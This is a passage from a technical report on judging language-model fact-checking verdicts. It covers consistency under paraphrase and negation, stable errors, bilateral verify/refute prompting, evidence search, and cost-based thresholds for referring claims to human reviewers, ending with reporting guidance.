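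Inconsistency under negation correlated positively with error on the prediction-site questions and negatively on the news questions. A second measure of inconsistency showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.67 and −0.13. Choosing a forecaster for its consistency under negation would have tended to yield a better one for the first set and, if anything, a worse one for the second. On this evidence, consistency under negation can't replace a test of accuracy when comparing models.

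The reversal doesn't prove that negation works differently on the two kinds of question, because there were few forecasters and correlations from small samples are very imprecise. With a dozen forecasters, for example, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.87, and one of −0.36 with a true value from about −0.77 to 0.27. These ranges overlap, so the true correlation could be weakly positive on both sets. Differences in training dates may also have affected the correlations, because a strong model with older training data can forecast recent events worse than a weaker model with newer data.

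Part of any positive correlation arises because stronger models tend to do better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. On the prediction-site questions, the negation check was hardly more informative than this exam. A correlation between models also doesn't mean that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate, and ArbitrageForecaster did not reliably improve accuracy this way.

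The paper also reports that Raj and colleagues found little to no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA. That benchmark targets misconceptions, so consistency would be expected to fail to track accuracy there.

These correlations compare forecasters with one another, so we can't use them to answer the first question, whether each forecaster's most consistent answers are also its most accurate.

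### Errors that survive every wording

A *stable error* occurs when the verifier gets every version of a claim wrong. The more of a verifier's errors are stable, the weaker its agreement across wordings is as evidence of accuracy.

Widely shared misconceptions are an obvious source of steady errors. People have repeated the claim about the Great Wall and the Moon in many different ways, so a model may have seen several of the tester's paraphrases during training and make the same mistake on each. Other models have learned from much of the same text, and the steady errors that Wu and colleagues found on statistics are averages over 16 models, so a second model may confirm the error instead of correcting it.

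Memorized falsehoods can be narrower. A wrong date of birth may have spread from one website to many others, or a fact may have changed after the model's training ended. The verifier may otherwise be reliable on the subject, so the tester has no reason to suspect the one bad verdict. Negating the claim doesn't help with either kind of error, because a verifier that accepts a falsehood will reject its negation, and the two verdicts will be consistent.

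A verifier that reads its evidence faithfully will also be wrong every time if every version of the claim comes with the same misleading document. A new search might reveal the problem, but more rewordings would not.

A verifier that gives every claim the same answer will be consistent across paraphrases, but it will contradict itself when a claim is negated. If it always answers "true" and 75% of the claims are true, it is 75% accurate, but agreement across paraphrases distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

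Training can turn unstable errors into stable ones. A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself can succeed by repeating the same wrong answer, as BERT did in Elazar and colleagues' experiment. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by training on correct answers, but even ordinary fine-tuning may make agreement a weaker sign of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found less support for the consistency hypothesis in a model fine-tuned to write database queries than in one given only a few examples in its prompt. They suggest that fine-tuning made the wrong answers less varied. Testers should therefore recheck how well agreement predicts accuracy whenever the model changes.

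Recent commercial models also make stable errors. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistical results for genes and asked them to select genes by fixed rules. In one task, which asked for the top 20 from a group of borderline cases, each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference list perfectly (Jaccard similarity 1.00), but GPT-5.2's overlapped little with it (0.14) and Claude's did not overlap at all (0.00).

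Riasat then compared two wordings of a similar request. Claude's lists were identical under both, GPT-5.2's had a similarity of 0.74, and Gemini's had a similarity of 0.08. This ranking was the reverse of the accuracy ranking on the borderline task, so a tester who trusted the model least affected by wording would have chosen Claude, which had no correct genes on that task.

The two wordings were not true paraphrases, though, because one emphasized statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Gemini may have been right to respond to the difference. Claude also failed the simplest selection task, and in another task it listed 20 genes per run that were not in the table, so it may not have processed the table properly. With one dataset and three models, the reversed order could easily be a coincidence. The identical wrong lists are harder to dismiss, since nothing in ten repetitions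 indicated an error.

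## Deciding when to accept, recheck or refer a claim

After comparing the verdicts on a claim, a tester can accept the verdict, recheck the claim automatically by clarifying its wording or finding more evidence, or refer the claim to a person. Referring every claim with conflicting verdicts takes up reviewers' time, but accepting every majority verdict lets through errors that the check could have caught.

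### Asking separately about verification and refutation

When a verifier can only answer "true" or "false", a tester can't tell whether it has conflicting information about a claim or none at all. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use *bilateral evaluation* to separate these cases, asking the verifier in one prompt whether it can verify the claim and in another whether it can refute it. "Cannot refute" does not count as support, so there are four possible outcomes.

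| Can verify? | Can refute? | Outcome | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | supported | Accept "true" if this outcome is reliable enough on labelled claims. |
| no | yes | refuted | Accept "false" on the same condition. |
| yes | yes | both | Look for an ambiguity, then compare the evidence on each side. Refer the claim if the conflict remains. |
| no | no | neither | Look for an ambiguity, then search for evidence. Refer the claim if the search settles nothing. |

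A result of "both", where the verifier verifies and refutes the same claim, is a contradiction unless the claim is ambiguous. "Neither" is consistent, but it doesn't always mean that the verifier lacks knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because accounts differ on who discovered it. GPT-4o also gave "neither" for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. Low doses protect some people but carry a risk of bleeding for others. More evidence won't settle either claim until the tester specifies which discovery or which patients it is about.

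The tester also shouldn't automatically publish "not enough evidence" when the outcome is "neither". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines a system whose rules withdraw a verdict if its evidence fails certain checks. The rules did no harm on claims based on Wikipedia, but on real claims from AVeriTeC the system lost more correct verdicts than it gained. It returned "not enough information" for 30 AVeriTeC claims. Only six had that label, and fact-checkers had refuted 19.

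Allen and colleagues tested bilateral evaluation on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They took 400 questions from each and paired half with a correct answer and half with a wrong one. In May 2025, they ran three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones (Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Each model answered both of the method's questions about a claim three times, and the majority answer to each was used, so each claim took six calls. For comparison, the models also judged each answer with a single true/false question.

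The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. Bilateral evaluation gives no verdict when the outcome is "both" or "neither", and its score covers only the remaining claims.

| Questions | Models | Bilateral score | Bilateral coverage | True/false score, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.608 | 50% | 0.559 |
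| SimpleQA | larger | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.624 | 50% | 0.570 |

The score rose by about 0.06 on average, but the models gave no verdict on 46% of the claims. Bilateral evaluation also used about twice as many tokens and took roughly 2.6 to 3 times as long.

The comparison gives bilateral evaluation an advantage, because the model had to give a verdict on every claim, including the hard ones, when asked the single question. A fairer test would withhold the same share of single-question verdicts, for example those where the model's repeated answers agreed least. Allen and colleagues argue that their method is more informative than a confidence threshold, but they didn't compare the two at equal coverage.

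Still, the withheld claims seem to have been hard. The larger models' true/false verdicts on the withheld SimpleQA claims were right only about 55% of the time, if we treat the scores as accuracies and assume that the single question was as accurate as bilateral evaluation on the claims that both answered.

The prompt strongly affected which outcome the models gave. With a short prompt, GPT-4o's outcome on SimpleQA was "both" for 6% of claims and "neither" for 20%. When a longer pair of prompts instructed it to look for supporting evidence in one call and build a case against the answer in the other, "both" rose to 56% and "neither" disappeared. Allen and colleagues attribute "both" to contradictions in the model's knowledge that rewording cannot resolve. But the ninefold increase suggests that many of these contradictions come from the instructions, since a model told to argue each side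 may succeed at both.

Withholding verdicts can also lower the score. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o Mini scored 0.538 on GPQA with the single question but 0.428 with bilateral evaluation, even though it gave verdicts on only 49% of the claims. It still leaned towards rejection when asked two questions, marking 46% of all claims as refuted and only 3% as supported, when half were correct.

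### Choosing how much evidence to look for

Some doubtful claims can be checked with a search and don't need to be referred to a person. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) use two signals to decide whether and how to search for evidence.

*Certainty* is the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the verifier's next word. If these are 0.80 and 0.15, certainty is 0.65. However, certainty is set to 1 whenever the two most likely words express the same verdict, such as "True" and "true". This can greatly overstate certainty. If those two words have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.27, and two forms of "false" have 0.25 and 0.20, the totals for "true" and "false" differ by only 0.10, but certainty is still set to 1.

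To measure *consistency*, the verifier generates several explanations of the claim assuming it is true and several assuming it is false. A second model estimates how strongly each pair of explanations conflicts, and consistency is one minus the average conflict. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned that the capital is Canberra should mention Canberra under both assumptions and score high.

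A high score doesn't always indicate knowledge, though. Vague explanations also score high because they rarely conflict. "Sydney is often mistaken for the capital" doesn't contradict "Canberra is the capital", yet Wang and colleagues present a similar pair as an example of weaker consistency. A model that argues for whichever side it is given will score low even if it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

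Two thresholds, one for each signal, divide the claims into four groups.

| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | Answer without searching. |
| high | low | Search for evidence on the point where the explanations conflict most. |
| low | high | Have the model identify what information is missing, then search for it. |
| low | low | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round. |

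Wang and colleagues compared the framework with four other fact-checking systems on three datasets. SciFact contains scientific claims, FELM-WK contains statements written by language models, and the HoVER claims they chose each require four linked pieces of evidence. The table gives F1 scores with GPT-4o as the verifier.

| Dataset | True claims: best other system | True claims: framework | False claims: best other system | False claims: framework |
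|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FELM-WK | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| HoVER | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The framework did best in all six comparisons using GPT-4o and in four of six using GPT-4o-mini. The SciFact and HoVER samples had only 187 and 190 claims, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The largest gain came with an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, whose F1 on false FELM-WK claims was 0.66 with the framework and 0.23 with FIRE. FIRE searches when the model's stated confidence is low, so an overconfident model may search too rarely, which would explain much of the difference.

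The results give less support for combining the two signals. Wang and colleagues compared confidence with actual accuracy for five models on the three datasets. The combined score was closer to accuracy than the model's stated confidence was in all 15 cases, but it was the best of the four measures in only five, while consistency alone was best in nine. The combined score still missed actual accuracy by 13 to 33 percentage points on average.

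When the model was certain but inconsistent, searching for the disputed point beat a general deep search on all three datasets, by 0.02 to 0.12 in macro-F1. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the paper's text contradicts its table about which search did better on two of the three datasets.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many searches the framework saved, so its efficiency is hard to judge. The framework also needs word probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. It never refers a claim to a person, so a tester would have to add that step for claims that remain doubtful after the search.

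### Setting the threshold on labelled claims

To decide how much agreement is enough, the tester runs the whole procedure on claims with known answers and counts the right and wrong verdicts at each level of agreement. The claims should resemble those the system will check in use.

In the earlier unanimity example, 86% of unanimous verdicts and 50% of split ones were right. If we accept unanimous verdicts and refer split ones, then out of 1,000 claims we accept 700, 100 of them with wrong verdicts, and refer 300, 150 of them with verdicts that were already right. Even if reviewers always find the right answer, 10% of all claims still end up with a wrong verdict. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for curating battery data, calculates this figure as the error rate among accepted items multiplied by coverage, here 14.3% × 70%.

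Referring claims for review is worthwhile when the reviews cost less than the errors they prevent. Reviewing the 300 split claims prevents 150 errors, so it is worthwhile if a review costs less than half as much as an error. Reviewing the 700 unanimous claims as well prevents another 100 errors, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than one seventh as much as an error. The next table gives the total cost of each policy, in units of the cost of one error.

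| Cost of a review | Accept everything | Refer split claims | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 | 130 | **100** |
| 0.2 | 250 | **160** | 200 |
| 0.6 | **250** | 280 | 600 |

Real reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that takes this into account. Let *q* be the chance that the verdict is right, *r* the chance that it is wrong after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the cost of an error. Accepting the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when

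*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

If reviewers get 5% of claims wrong, referring a split claim is worthwhile only when the burden of the review is less than 0.45 times the harm of an error. For a unanimous claim, the limit is about 0.09 times that harm.

An automatic recheck can come before the review. Suppose it costs *k*, settles a share *s* of the split claims, and gets a share *e* of those wrong. If reviewers are always right, the recheck pays when

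*k* < *s*(*c* − *eL*)

For example, suppose we count each review as 0.2 of an error. A recheck that settles half of the claims and gets 10% of those wrong saves up to 0.05 of an error per claim, before counting the effort of the recheck itself. If it gets 20% or more of those wrong, it saves nothing and isn't worth running.

The two kinds of wrong verdict may also have different costs. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses a standard rule for choosing between accepting, deferring and rejecting to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Applied to claims, with reviewers who are always right, the rule gives two thresholds:

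- accept "true" if the claim's probability is at least 1 − *c*/*L*₁, where *L*₁ is the cost of calling a false claim true;
- accept "false" if the probability is at most *c*/*L*₂, where *L*₂ is the cost of calling a true claim false.

If a review has a loss of 1, calling a false claim true a loss of 10 and calling a true claim false a loss of 4, the model should call a claim true when its probability of being true is above 0.90 and false when it is below 0.25. A person should review the claims in between. These thresholds minimize expected loss only if the probabilities are calibrated.

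A vote may be too coarse for such thresholds. If accepting a verdict requires 90% confidence and unanimous verdicts are right 86% of the time, the system will refer every claim. Derner found a similar problem in two of six model configurations, where a system that relied only on the vote never carried out clear instructions. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved it. A fact-checker could similarly combine agreement with stated confidence.

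Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but it doesn't always make the accepted verdicts more accurate. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that detect invented citations. One tool wrongly flagged 5.1% of genuine citations overall and 5.6% when it withheld judgement on entries it could not verify, so withholding did not lower the false alarm rate. The tester should therefore plot the error rate at each level of coverage before choosing a threshold.

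A larger labelled set gives a more precise estimate of the error rate. If 700 of 1,000 claims get unanimous verdicts and 100 of those verdicts are wrong, the result is compatible with a true error rate of about 12% to 17%. With 100 claims and 10 errors among 70 unanimous verdicts, the range is about 8% to 24%, which is too wide to decide whether reviewing unanimous verdicts is worthwhile. After choosing a threshold, the tester should measure its error rate on a separate labelled set, because the threshold that did best on the first set may have done so partly by luck.

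If reviewers can't handle every referred claim, they should start with those where a review would prevent the most errors, which aren't necessarily those most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Suppose one verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong, but no evidence exists that would help a reviewer improve on it. Another has a 20% chance of being wrong, which a review would cut to 2%. Reviewing the second would prevent more errors.

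### Failures and their signs

Ambiguous claims and faulty negations cause correct verdicts to be flagged for review. This may be happening if reviewers rarely change the flagged verdicts, or if the flags cluster on one kind of sentence, such as negations with "never". Reviewers should record whether the rewording kept the claim's meaning and the negation correctly negated it, so that the tester can fix the wording instead of raising the threshold.

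With identical longer prompts on SimpleQA, the outcome was "both" for 59% of claims with the GPT models and 20% with the Claude models. A rule that refers every claim with this outcome would therefore create about three times as much work if carried over from the Claude models to the GPT models.

The topic can matter as much as the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own answers, then kept the 80% in which it was most confident. Of those answers, 27.1% were wrong on ARC-Challenge's science questions and 39.5% on TruthfulQA. Derner set all thresholds using household instructions, where his method was significantly cheaper than the simpler ones in all 18 comparisons. With the same thresholds, it was significantly cheaper in only 9 of 18 comparisons in two new robot settings and 10 of 18 on an outside benchmark, but never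 significantly more expensive.

A change in coverage is a warning sign, but a small change can accompany a large rise in errors. When the verifier in the unanimity example is used on the harder claims, on which it is right half the time, coverage falls only from 70% to 60%, but the number of wrong verdicts accepted per 1,000 claims doubles from 100 to 200. If a review counts as 0.2 of an error, the best policy is now to review every claim. The tester needs fresh labelled claims from the new topic to detect the rise in errors.

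Reviewers may trust unanimous verdicts too much. "Ten out of ten versions agree" may sound like ten separate opinions, but all ten come from the same model. A reviewer who approves every unanimous verdict corrects none of the errors among them, so the review wastes money. To check for this, the tester can hide the verdict and the vote count from some reviewers. If the reviewers who see both correct far fewer wrong verdicts, they are probably relying on the count.

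Reviewers can also misread a referral as a sign that the claim is false. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) withheld a verdict on 6 of 95 claims, and three of the six were true.

The 100 errors among the accepted claims triggered no flag because the model was consistently wrong across the versions tested. Reviewers who see only referred claims will never find these errors, and their records may make the system look safer than it is. The tester therefore also has to send them a random sample of accepted claims. A sample of ten is too small, because at an error rate of one in seven it will contain no errors about 21% of the time. With 50 claims, the chance is below 0.1%.

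### What to report

Accuracy on accepted claims means little without coverage, the share of claims the system answers, because a system can improve its accuracy by answering only easy claims. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore treats neither figure as sufficient alone. Coverage also depends on the prompt. In *HALLMARK*, rewording the prompt raised the share of citations that Claude Sonnet marked as uncertain from 2.0% to 8.7%. A report should include the following so that others can judge the check.

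| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Versions | the wording of every version and prompt, how the tester checked them, and how many the tester discarded |
| Test conditions | the model, date and settings, the source of the claims, and whether every version came with the same evidence |
| Noise floor | how often the verdict changed when the wording stayed the same |
| Contradictions | the share of claim–negation pairs with both accepted and the share with both rejected, listed separately, plus the share of "not enough evidence" verdicts |
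| Accuracy by agreement | the number of claims and of correct verdicts at each level, such as five of five, four of five and three of five |
| Coverage | the number of claims accepted, rechecked and referred, with the errors found in a random sample of accepted claims |
| Calls per claim | all calls, including repetitions, searches and rechecks |

Counts are more useful than percentages here. If readers know that 700 verdicts were accepted, 100 of them wrong, and 300 were referred, 150 of them already right, they can work out how uncertain the error rates are. They can also judge whether the same threshold would suit them, given how much harm a wrong verdict would do and how much work a referral would take.
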